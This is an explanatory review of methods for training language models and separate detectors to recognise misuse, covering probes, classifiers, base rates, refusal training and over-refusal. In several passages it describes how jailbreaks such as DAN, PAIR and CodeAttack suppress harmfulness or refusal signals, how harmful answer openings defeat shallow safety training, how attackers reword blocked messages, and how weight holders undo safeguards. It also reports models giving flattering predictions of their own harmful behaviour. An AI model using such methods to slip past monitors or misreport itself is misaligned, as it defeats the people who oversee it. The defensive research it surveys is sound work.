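# Training language models to recognise abuse and unusual behaviour as a defence against misuse

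## What it means to train a model to recognise misuse

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants and coding agents run on such models. Misuse means using a model for a harmful purpose that its developer forbids. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the rulebook for the company's Claude models, restricts how people use the models but does not exclude whole industries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025. Its cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic chose the most notable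 cases, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

Staff can't read every conversation on a large service, so developers train models to recognise misuse. They train either the *answering model*, which replies to the user, or a separate *detector*, which monitors the conversation. "Recognise" here means only that the model produces a word, a score or an action that differs reliably between harmful and harmless use.

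### Fine-tuning

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. In the first and longest phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen material. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names the two usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write examples of the reply they want, and training adjusts the weights to make such replies more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies, a scoring model built from human preferences grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more probable. *Safety fine-tuning* applies either method to material that includes harmful requests, usually alongside harmless ones so that the model does not learn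 to decline everything.

Detectors are trained by the same procedure, but with a different target output. For example, in *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to answer "safe" or "unsafe" about a conversation, and used the probability of that first word as the detector's score. In both cases the model learns from examples. How it treats a request unlike any of those examples has to be tested, and most of the disagreement about these defences starts with that question.

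### Where recognition can sit

The simplest place to build in recognition of misuse is the model that answers the user. That model already reads the whole conversation, so recognising misuse there takes no extra computation, but the recognition is normally visible only in what the model does next. There is also no second defence if an attacker persuades the model to comply.

A separate detector reads the prompt, the answer or both, and can block the exchange regardless of what the answering model was about to do. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, sorts them partly by when they act (before, during or after the model writes its answer) and partly by how much they read at once (single tokens, a whole prompt or answer, or the whole session). How much a detector reads matters because an attacker can split a harmful task into messages that each look harmless. Anthropic's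 Constitutional Classifiers are detectors of this kind. Their newer version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads each answer together with the prompt, because an answer in agreed code words looks harmless on its own.

A *probe* is much smaller. While a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and a linear probe takes a weighted sum of them:

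score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one point in the text, w and b are numbers that training fits on labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the answering model. The probe adds almost no computation because the answering model has already produced the activations, but only someone with access to the model's internals can attach one. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies a probe to coding sessions and finds that it makes most of its detections before the answer begins.

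A model can also be trained to recognise misuse after it has responded. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude append a short assessment to each finished exchange. Claude records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, then adds a one-sentence explanation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Both figures measure agreement with another model, so they don't account for misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

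Late review cannot stop the first harmful answer, but it gives the attacker no signal. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！*, reported that the same assessments, used as a live block, lowered attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because a block shows an attacker which message to reword. Review can also gather evidence over time. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a service for business customers designed to find misuse spread across many requests, while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Developers combine these layers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes human review alongside several classifiers that run at once during a conversation, each detecting one type of harm.

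### Abuse and anomaly

A detector can be trained to recognise *abuse*, where the content or purpose of a conversation is harmful, or *anomaly*, where the behaviour departs from normal use, whatever its purpose. A polite request for instructions to make a nerve agent is abuse, even though it may be phrased just like an ordinary chemistry question. If someone pastes in forty pages of a Victorian railway timetable and asks for the stations sorted by number of vowels, the request is anomalous but harmless.

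An abuse detector needs a definition of harm and labelled examples of it. An anomaly detector needs only a record of ordinary use. It flags whatever doesn't fit that record well, so in principle it can detect an attack that nobody has yet described. Network security engineers faced the same choice decades ago. Tools that match the signatures of known attacks miss new ones, while tools that flag any departure from a profile of normal activity overwhelm their operators with false alarms.

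Perplexity filters show how narrow an anomaly signal can be. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. Some early automated jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to withhold) attached unreadable strings to the request, and a perplexity filter can catch those. Wang and colleagues note that the filter is useful only against attacks of this kind. A jailbreak written in fluent prose scores about the same as ordinary text.

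Wording can also mislead an abuse detector. Ding and colleagues cite a test question about how to kill a Python process, which is a routine way to stop a stuck program. Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify, because the same request may come from someone protecting a network or someone breaking into one. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, add that most people who ask for security help are defenders. For some requests, the text doesn't show whether the user intends misuse, so better training on single messages can't solve the problem, though the account's history might help. This is one reason to keep an anomaly signal as evidence even where it would be a poor basis for a verdict.

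### Recognising and refusing

Models can recognise that a request is harmful without refusing it, or refuse it without recognising the harm. Ding and colleagues tested seven models on 500 disguised harmful requests, using two tasks: responding to the request and saying whether it was harmful. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), identified 100% of the requests as harmful but resisted only 21%. The 100% may overstate its ability to recognise harm, because every request in the set was harmful and a model that called everything harmful would have scored the same.

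A model can also refuse a harmless request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding one fixed pattern of numbers to a model's activations caused refusals in a test on 100 harmless instructions. The experimenters scored each reply separately for stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and for harmful content. Both scores are needed because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a reply can open with an apology and still supply the harmful material.

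Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, borrow a tool from psychology, signal detection theory, to pull the two apart. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a share into a position on the normal bell curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well refusals separate unsafe from safe. The second, c, measures reluctance to refuse, and a lower value means a readier refusal. Take an invented model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones: d′ is 2.56 and c is 0. Now suppose that new instructions make it refuse 96% and 21%. Its d′ is still 2.56, while c has dropped to −0.47. Anyone who looked only at the unsafe requests would report a safer model, when the model has merely become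 quicker to say no.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found much this pattern in 13 real models under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Discriminability (d′) changed by a smaller amount and less consistently. It was 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. It depended far more on the model than on the prompt, so telling a model to be careful is a weak substitute for using one that discriminates better. These results are limited because the three most advanced models were tested on only about 30 requests each, and because a d′ computed from refusals cannot show when a model recognised a harmful request but helped anyway.

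### Error rates and base rates

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks a *threshold* above which the system raises a flag. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. For example, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This figure is the share of all conversations flagged, which is close to the false-positive rate as long as nearly all the conversations are harmless.

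The ranking of two detectors can depend on the threshold. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* tested detectors on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless single requests, and the probe had the best estimated score averaged over all thresholds. But three language-model classifiers beat it at false-positive rates below 10%, where a real service has to operate. The evaluation also includes harmless coding sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens, and a monitor that repeatedly checks such a long session has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session of 1,000 checks would trigger at least one about 9.5% of the time.

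A single accuracy figure can be misleading when misuse is rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a mathematical treatment of monitors, gives another reason to separate missed cases from false alarms. Missed cases determine how often the defence fails, while false alarms determine how much help honest users lose.

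The share of traffic that is in fact malicious is the *base rate*, and it decides what an alarm is worth. Here is an illustrative case with invented numbers. A service handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000, or 1,000 in all, are malicious, and its detector catches 95% of those. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the detector raises 950 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so 16% of its alarms are right. With a false-positive rate of 1%, which sounds respectable, the false alarms number about 100,000 and fewer than 1% of alarms are right. In general, for base rate p, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

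share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

| Malicious share of traffic | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 8 in 100 | 0.05% | 760,000 | 4,600 | 99% |
| 8 in 100 | 1% | 760,000 | 92,000 | 89% |

The lower half of the table assumes that roughly 8% of real queries are malicious, a figure that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) bases on earlier studies of real chatbot conversations. The paper's own example uses a weaker detector that correctly classifies about 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones, and 44% of its flags are correct. The share of queries seeking help with a biological weapon is surely far smaller than 8%, so no single base rate fits every kind of misuse.

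Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit an intrusion detection system more than missed attacks do. According to the abstract of the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the false-alarm rate needed may in some cases be too low to achieve.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If 16% of flags are real, a reviewer reads about six conversations for each real case, which a staffed team can manage, but automatic bans on the same evidence would mostly hit innocent people. If only 1% are real, as with self-assessment, the reviewer reads more than a hundred. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic handles this by grouping the flags by organisation every night. A harmless account with 20 conversations a day would produce a false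 flag about every five days, so an account with ten flags in one day stands out. Grouping works less well for people whose legitimate work often resembles misuse, such as security researchers, because their false alarms come in clusters.

### What the attacker can see and change

All these rates describe a given stream of traffic, and an attacker can change the stream. How easily depends on the attacker's position.

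- With *black-box* access the attacker sends prompts and sees only replies, including any notice that the system has blocked something. An ordinary customer of a closed service is in this position.
- With *white-box* access the attacker also sees the model's internals, and can calculate which changes to a prompt would lower a detector's score. The defence itself still runs as the developer built it. Researchers often grant themselves this access to find out how bad things could get.
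- An attacker who *holds the weights* runs a private copy. Such a person can fine-tune the model again or alter its activations directly. A separate detector or a later review is no obstacle, because the attacker need not run either.

Real cases fall between these positions. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a study of image classifiers, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list what a defender might reveal or keep secret: the model's design, its weights, the training method and data, any randomness in the defence, and whether the attacker can send queries and see full scores or only the final label. They hold that a credible test should give the attacker at least the design, the training method and the ability to send queries. Keeping the weights secret also protects less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues describe automated attacks that transfer from one model to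 another, so an attacker can practise on an open model before attacking a closed one.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A *static attack* is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. Most benchmarks consist of static attacks because they take few resources to run, are repeatable and are the same for every defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues require the attacker to start only once the defence is complete, and to start again if the defender changes it.

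Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single 2018 conference, all of which had held up in their own authors' tests. Seven relied on an effect that merely misdirected the standard attacks. Using attacks designed for each defence, and staying within the limits its authors had set, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the six resized and padded each picture at random. Its authors' strongest attack had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%, and an attack that allowed for the randomness reduced it to zero. The other two defences, which had both trained on attack examples, kept their published figures. Images differ from conversations in many ways, so these results do not predict how any language-model detector will fare, but they do show that competent researchers can test their own defence in good faith and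 be wrong about it.

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose a detector stops 99% of the attacks on the list. If each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 would give 95%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be lower if they all fail for the same reason, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure. Once an attempt has worked, the attacker can repeat it or build on it, and the 1% figure no longer describes the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

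The list of attacks also includes only those already known. A developer who trains a detector on known jailbreaks and tests it on others from the same families learns how well it recognises those families. This test is useful because a poor result is enough to show that the defence is inadequate, since a defence that fails against old attacks will fail against new ones. But a good result doesn't show whether the defence would withstand someone who studies it and looks for a way around it.

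## Experiments that train the answering model itself

Language models often recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Ding and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B recognised 100% of harmful requests and resisted 21%, and smaller models show a similar gap. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B identified 84% of 500 disguised requests and resisted 8%. In another of the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B identified 100% and resisted 34%. These tests also contained only harmful requests.

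If the model already has the information, teaching it more about harm may achieve little, and the useful step is to train it so that its behaviour depends on that information.

### Why recognition doesn't lead to refusal

Part of the explanation is that asking for a judgement changes what the model computes. Ding, Kuang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the prompt in three models. Plain harmful requests and harmless requests fell on opposite sides of a boundary. Disguised harmful requests shifted towards the harmless side, and adding an instruction to judge the request moved them back towards the harmful side. The researchers also deleted words one at a time to find the 15 that most influenced the output. The overlap between those words and the underlying harmful request (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.16 when Qwen2.5-7B was answering and 0.33 when it was judging. Recognition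 rates measured by asking the model for a judgement therefore overstate what it detects while answering.

Their defence, SAGE, involves no training. It adds instructions to check each request for harm and instructions on how to respond based on the result. Average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67% to 1% across seven existing attacks. Both sets of instructions mattered. On Gemma 2, two of the attacks succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 0% with SAGE, 84% without the checking instructions, and 87% without the instructions on how to respond. But these percentages count every reply that lacks a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. A separate grader scored harm from 1 to 5, and by that measure the checking instructions alone did help, lowering the average from 4.45 to 2.05.

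Inside the model, harmfulness and refusal are partly separate signals. Researchers usually extract such a signal as a *direction*, the difference between two averages:

v = mean activations on harmful prompts − mean activations on harmless prompts

They then scale v to length one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) took activations at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes some fixed formatting after the instruction. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to comply, while those at the end of the prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse.

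Zhao and colleagues altered both signals to test whether the model uses them, which clusters alone can't show. They appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model normally replied "No", but adding the harmfulness direction to its activations changed the reply to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place, although the same change makes models refuse harmless requests. The refusal direction thus controls whether the model declines a request without changing its assessment of whether the request is harmful.

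Jailbreaks differ in whether they exploit this separation. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three known attacks. Prompts from an attack called DAN left the harmfulness signal high and lowered the refusal signal, as the recognition gap would predict. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal instead. CodeAttack lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. Once the model had begun its harmful answer, both signals returned strongly under DAN and PAIR and weakly under CodeAttack, but the model continued answering.

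### Why the first words matter so much

Refusal training mostly affects the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared how safety-trained models and their counterparts without safety training predicted each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards.

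They also showed that a model can look safe merely because its answer opens with a refusal. Without safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When the experimenters made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%, because the model had learned from ordinary text that refusals tend to continue as refusals. Conversely, when the answer opened with harmful text, safety-trained models gave harmful answers over 50% of the time, up from near zero.

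Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals don't write answers that start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it isn't trained to recover from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training changes the weights most where the model's prediction is still uncertain. Suppose that, once a refusal has begun, the untrained model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. At the start of training, the sensitivity of its predictions to the weights is then less than

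C √(2ε)

where C is a cap on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores. If ε is 0.02, the limit is 0.2C, and it shrinks towards zero as the text becomes more predictable. The later words of a refusal therefore teach the model little, and the opening absorbs most of the training. The theorem supports the direction of this effect better than its size. In two Llama models, predictability did rise steeply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues regard a probability of about 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose. At that level the formula gives C, which promises no reduction at all.

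Several training methods address this weakness. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal, which often made it more robust to common attacks. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to try to keep the model recognising malicious intent after the answer has started. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still relies mostly on the early tokens but changes what they contain. Its model writes an assessment and a decision before it answers, so the outcome no longer depends on a stock apology.

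HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, works on the activations. Let p_harm and p_ref measure how closely the activations line up with the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, training adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which disappears only when both signals exceed a margin m. For a harmless prompt, any positive signal incurs a penalty. The same rule applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that recognition arriving late can still trigger a refusal. Average success over four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B. CodeAttack fell only from 35% to 29%, because HARC strengthens a signal that exists and CodeAttack leaves it little to strengthen.

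### Self-Guard: judging the answer after writing it

*Self-Guard* (2023), an early method, trains a model to answer the question, review its answer and append a tag, [harmful] or [harmless]. A few lines of code then remove the tag and either deliver the answer or replace it with a fixed message. Because the model makes its decision after answering, it can consider its own answer as well as the question.

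Training has two stages:

1. *Tag learning* teaches the model to classify text. The experimenters took passages that people had already labelled for toxicity and had a language model explain why each was harmful or harmless. They added a one-sentence conclusion by hand. The model being trained receives the passage and learns to produce the explanation followed by the conclusion.
2. *Behaviour learning* teaches the habit of tagging. The training examples are questions with complete answers, some harmful and some not, each ending in the correct tag. A standing instruction to add the tag appears both in training and in use.

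Both stages use the ordinary fine-tuning loss. At each position in the target text, the loss is larger the lower the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and training changes the weights to reduce the total. Without tag learning, attack success on Vicuna v1.1, an open chat model with little safety training, was 9.75%, compared with 5.20% after both stages. Models trained without behaviour learning never added a tag, even though they were instructed to.

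The 5.20% is an average over 200 harmful questions, asked plainly and under nine fixed attacks. The untrained model's average was 61.1%. On a broader set, which combined 666 jailbreak prompts from the internet with 390 questions, the success rate fell only from 56.1% to 38.2%. The difference is mainly due to the broader set's questions, which cover 13 topics that OpenAI's policy then forbade. Some of those topics, such as financial advice, are not harmful in the ordinary sense.

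| Topic | Untrained | After Self-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 45.2% | 8.5% |
| Hate | 56.7% | 3.5% |
| Fraud | 54.7% | 3.5% |
| Legal advice | 55.9% | 78.2% |
| Financial advice | 52.0% | 87.1% |
| Health advice | 62.4% | 86.5% |

The model had learned the definition of harm in its training data and applied it fairly well, but that definition didn't cover questions about pensions. The attack success rate on the advice topics even rose, perhaps because Self-Guard encourages the model to answer everything and rely on the tag. When the experimenters added training examples for each forbidden topic, the overall rate fell to 8.6%. This result is encouraging mainly for misuse that a developer can list in advance.

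Self-Guard also depends on a single tag, which an attacker might learn to manipulate. Replacing the tags with secret code words barely changed performance, so the model can learn other tags. The experiment didn't test whether keeping the tag secret stops an attacker, because none of its attacks targeted the tag.

### SDGO: the model's judgement as a reward

SDGO, the method of Ding and colleagues, tries to stop the model from writing harmful answers, whereas Self-Guard lets the model write them and then hides them. SDGO uses reinforcement learning, with the model's own verdicts in place of a separate scoring model.

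Each of three rounds uses 2,000 fresh prompts. They include harmful requests, harmless requests, and both kinds wrapped in four known attack methods. The harmless requests in disguise are important, because without them the model could learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The current version of the model writes eight answers to each prompt. It then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was appropriate to the request. Those three verdicts determine the reward:

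| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the answer | Reward if appropriate | Reward if inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The column for inappropriate answers penalises needless refusals and harmless replies that wander off the subject.

Here is an invented case. The model receives a disguised request for help with fraud and judges it harmful. Two of its eight answers are clear refusals, which earn +1 each, and six give the help, which earn −1 each. Training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

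advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each refusal has an advantage of about +1.73 and each harmful answer about −0.58. Training makes the refusals more probable and the harmful answers less probable, and also penalises the model for drifting too far from the original model.

If the disguise also fools the model when it judges, the model will call the request safe and the harmful answers safe and appropriate, which earns them +0.5. A refusal would count as inappropriate and earn −0.5, so training would push the model towards complying. SDGO can make the model's behaviour match its judgement, but it cannot correct a wrong judgement.

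In the main test, the method reduced average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 81% to 0% across 480 prompts built with the four attack methods used in training. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced it to 6%. GPT-4o, rather than the trained model, graded the answers.

The evidence on unfamiliar attacks is more limited. Ding and colleagues tested two attack methods that were absent from training, with 50 prompts each. SDGO reduced the attack success rate from 32% to 4% for one method and from 20% to 0% for the other. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the rates to 10% and 0%. In total, 2 of the 100 prompts succeeded against SDGO and 5 against ordinary fine-tuning, a difference too small to establish which generalises better. Even 0 successes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

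All of these attacks were static. Ding and colleagues applied existing methods and did not design an attack around SDGO's reward or blind spots. Self-Guard and HARC were not tested against attacks designed around them either, as Chua and colleagues say. They add that someone who has the model's weights can undo HARC with about 160 harmful training examples.

In a side experiment, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,520 further examples of judging harmful prompts. This extra practice at recognising harm barely changed how untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered, reducing attack success from 51% to 46%.

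### The cost in refused harmless requests

A model can reach a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything, so experimenters also measure over-refusal. The usual test is XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as the earlier one about killing a Python process. The score is the share of these questions that the model refuses, and lower is better.

SDGO raised this share from 2% to 6% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 6% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 17% and 12%. Chua and colleagues compared more methods on the same two models:

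| Training method | Attack success, Llama | XSTest refusals, Llama | Attack success, Qwen | XSTest refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 32.4% | 16.5% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse answers. RepBend changes the activations that harmful text produces. On Qwen, RepBend has the lowest attack success rate, 1.9%, but the trained model refuses every XSTest question, so the low rate isn't evidence that it recognises misuse. HARC lowers both attack success and over-refusal, which simply making the model more reluctant to answer could not do.

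Scores are safest to compare within a single table, because papers can report different scores for the same model on the same test. Ding and colleagues report that untrained Qwen2.5-7B refuses 2% of XSTest questions, while Chua and colleagues report 9.1%. Ding and colleagues count refusals by searching for set phrases, including "It's important to", which can also open a helpful answer.

XSTest also covers only one kind of mistake. A competent model can find an innocent reading of its questions, but a defender's request for security help may not have one.

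### Training models to reason about written policies

Developers of the most capable models now rely heavily on *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI researchers introduced a safety method for such models called deliberative alignment. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, a reasoning model without safety training receives written specifications for each category of harm and produces reasoning that applies them. Developers fine-tune the model on that reasoning and then continue with reinforcement learning.

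The aim is a model that can find the relevant rule and apply it unprompted. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) notes that the alternative, putting the full policies in every prompt, makes the prompts very long. Policy training also teaches the model to consider the request before committing to an answer, which SAGE instructs a model to do. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gives this idea some support, as it found that reasoning models generally followed written specifications better than models that answer directly.

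A policy can also allow responses between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that all GPT-5 models use a training method called safe-completions, which trains the model to help as much as it safely can. The method grades the content of the answer instead of the decision to refuse. This suits requests with both good and bad uses, where a general explanation may be harmless but detailed instructions may not be.

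Recent models have improved by their developers' own measures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, trained with new robustness techniques, is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sessions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and an over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. Results in cybersecurity are more mixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in coding sessions much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

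These reports describe finished products, so they rarely isolate the effect of one training method. In the Opus 5 card, for example, safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai further improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that such instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses, so the gain is more meaningful if refusals of harmless requests did not rise under the same instructions.

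### Can a model judge itself?

Self-Guard and SDGO both assume that a model's verdicts on its own answers are good enough to act on. A related assumption, that a model can predict how it tends to behave, has done poorly in tests. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, covering matters such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. In one evaluation, the models predicted, for each of many school and university subjects, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The study then compared the predictions with measured behaviour, using a correlation in which 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

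Given only a description of the situation, the models scored 0.04. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but the same models scored 0.28 when they saw those questions and predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Other models' predictions about themselves fitted the target model even better, at 0.35. The self-descriptions seem to draw on a general picture of AI assistants and include little specific to the model itself. They were also flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The most advanced models did not do detectably better, although the test could have missed a small improvement.

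This doesn't refute the training methods, because the tasks differ. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to forecast how often they would behave a certain way across many situations. In SDGO and Self-Guard, and in the self-assessments that Anthropic collects from Claude, the model judges a text it can read. A model may be poor at forecasting its own behaviour and still judge a text competently. The study does undermine any safety case that relies on a model's statement that it would refuse.

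The flattering bias is still a reason for caution, because if it carried over from forecasts to verdicts, a model would judge its own harmful answers too leniently and SDGO would reward some of them. GPT-4o recorded low attack success, which suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale with familiar attacks. An outside grader would be most useful on unfamiliar attacks, where the model's own judgement is least reliable.

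Training models on self-knowledge is only a partial solution. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, and the models' predictions improved mainly on the kinds of question in the training data. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so each model had partly learned to predict an earlier version of itself. SDGO reduces this problem by collecting new answers and verdicts from the updated model in every round.

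## Experiments that train a separate detector

Training a separate detector, unlike training the answering model, does not change the product that customers use. Developers can therefore retrain the detector whenever the definition of misuse changes, and can make it stricter by moving a threshold. However, the detector requires extra computation on every conversation, and much of the research on detectors focuses on reducing this computation without missing more attacks.

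### Turning a language model into a detector

Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023. Inan and colleagues started from the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on examples with four parts:

- a numbered list of harm categories, each with a description
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
- the conversation
- the required form of the output.

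The correct output was "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. The six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

The detector's score is the probability of the first word of this verdict:

score = P(first output token is "unsafe" | categories, conversation)

The labelled data consisted of 13,997 prompts, each with a response. The developers used three quarters of it for fine-tuning and kept the rest for evaluation. The prompts came from an Anthropic collection of conversations about harmlessness. A Llama model wrote the responses, some compliant and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) labelled them. The data covered topics unevenly, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm.

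Inan and colleagues also wanted the detector to apply whatever list of categories it received, instead of memorising one list. They randomly deleted categories from the training examples. When they deleted all the categories that a conversation violated, they changed its label to "safe". As a result, a customer can write new categories and use them without training the detector further.

On held-back data from its own developers, Llama Guard scored 0.945 for prompts. The score is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all detection rates, and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764, but it was built for different categories. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations that neither system had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588. Part of the drop may be because harmful messages are rarer in ToxicChat, which lowers this measure. Even so,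 a detector's score on its developers' own data is a poor predictor of how well it will do on other data.

Meta has since released two direct successors that are still in use, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. Microsoft's model card *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists 14 harm categories and eight languages for the first, which still takes its score from the first token. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights and judges images as well as text, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

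Other developers have made larger changes to the design. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, also detects whether an answer is a refusal. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, for content that some services allow and others don't. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a version that scores an answer token by token as the answering model writes it. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) is one of several detectors that write out their reasoning before the verdict. The detector in *ProGuard* (2025) can name a new category of harm when no category on its list fits.

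Detectors have also become smaller. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one that produces all its labels in a single pass instead of writing them out. It performs about as well as detectors 23 to 90 times its size, but it can wrongly flag harmless uses of alarming words and has difficulty detecting harmful requests framed as role play.

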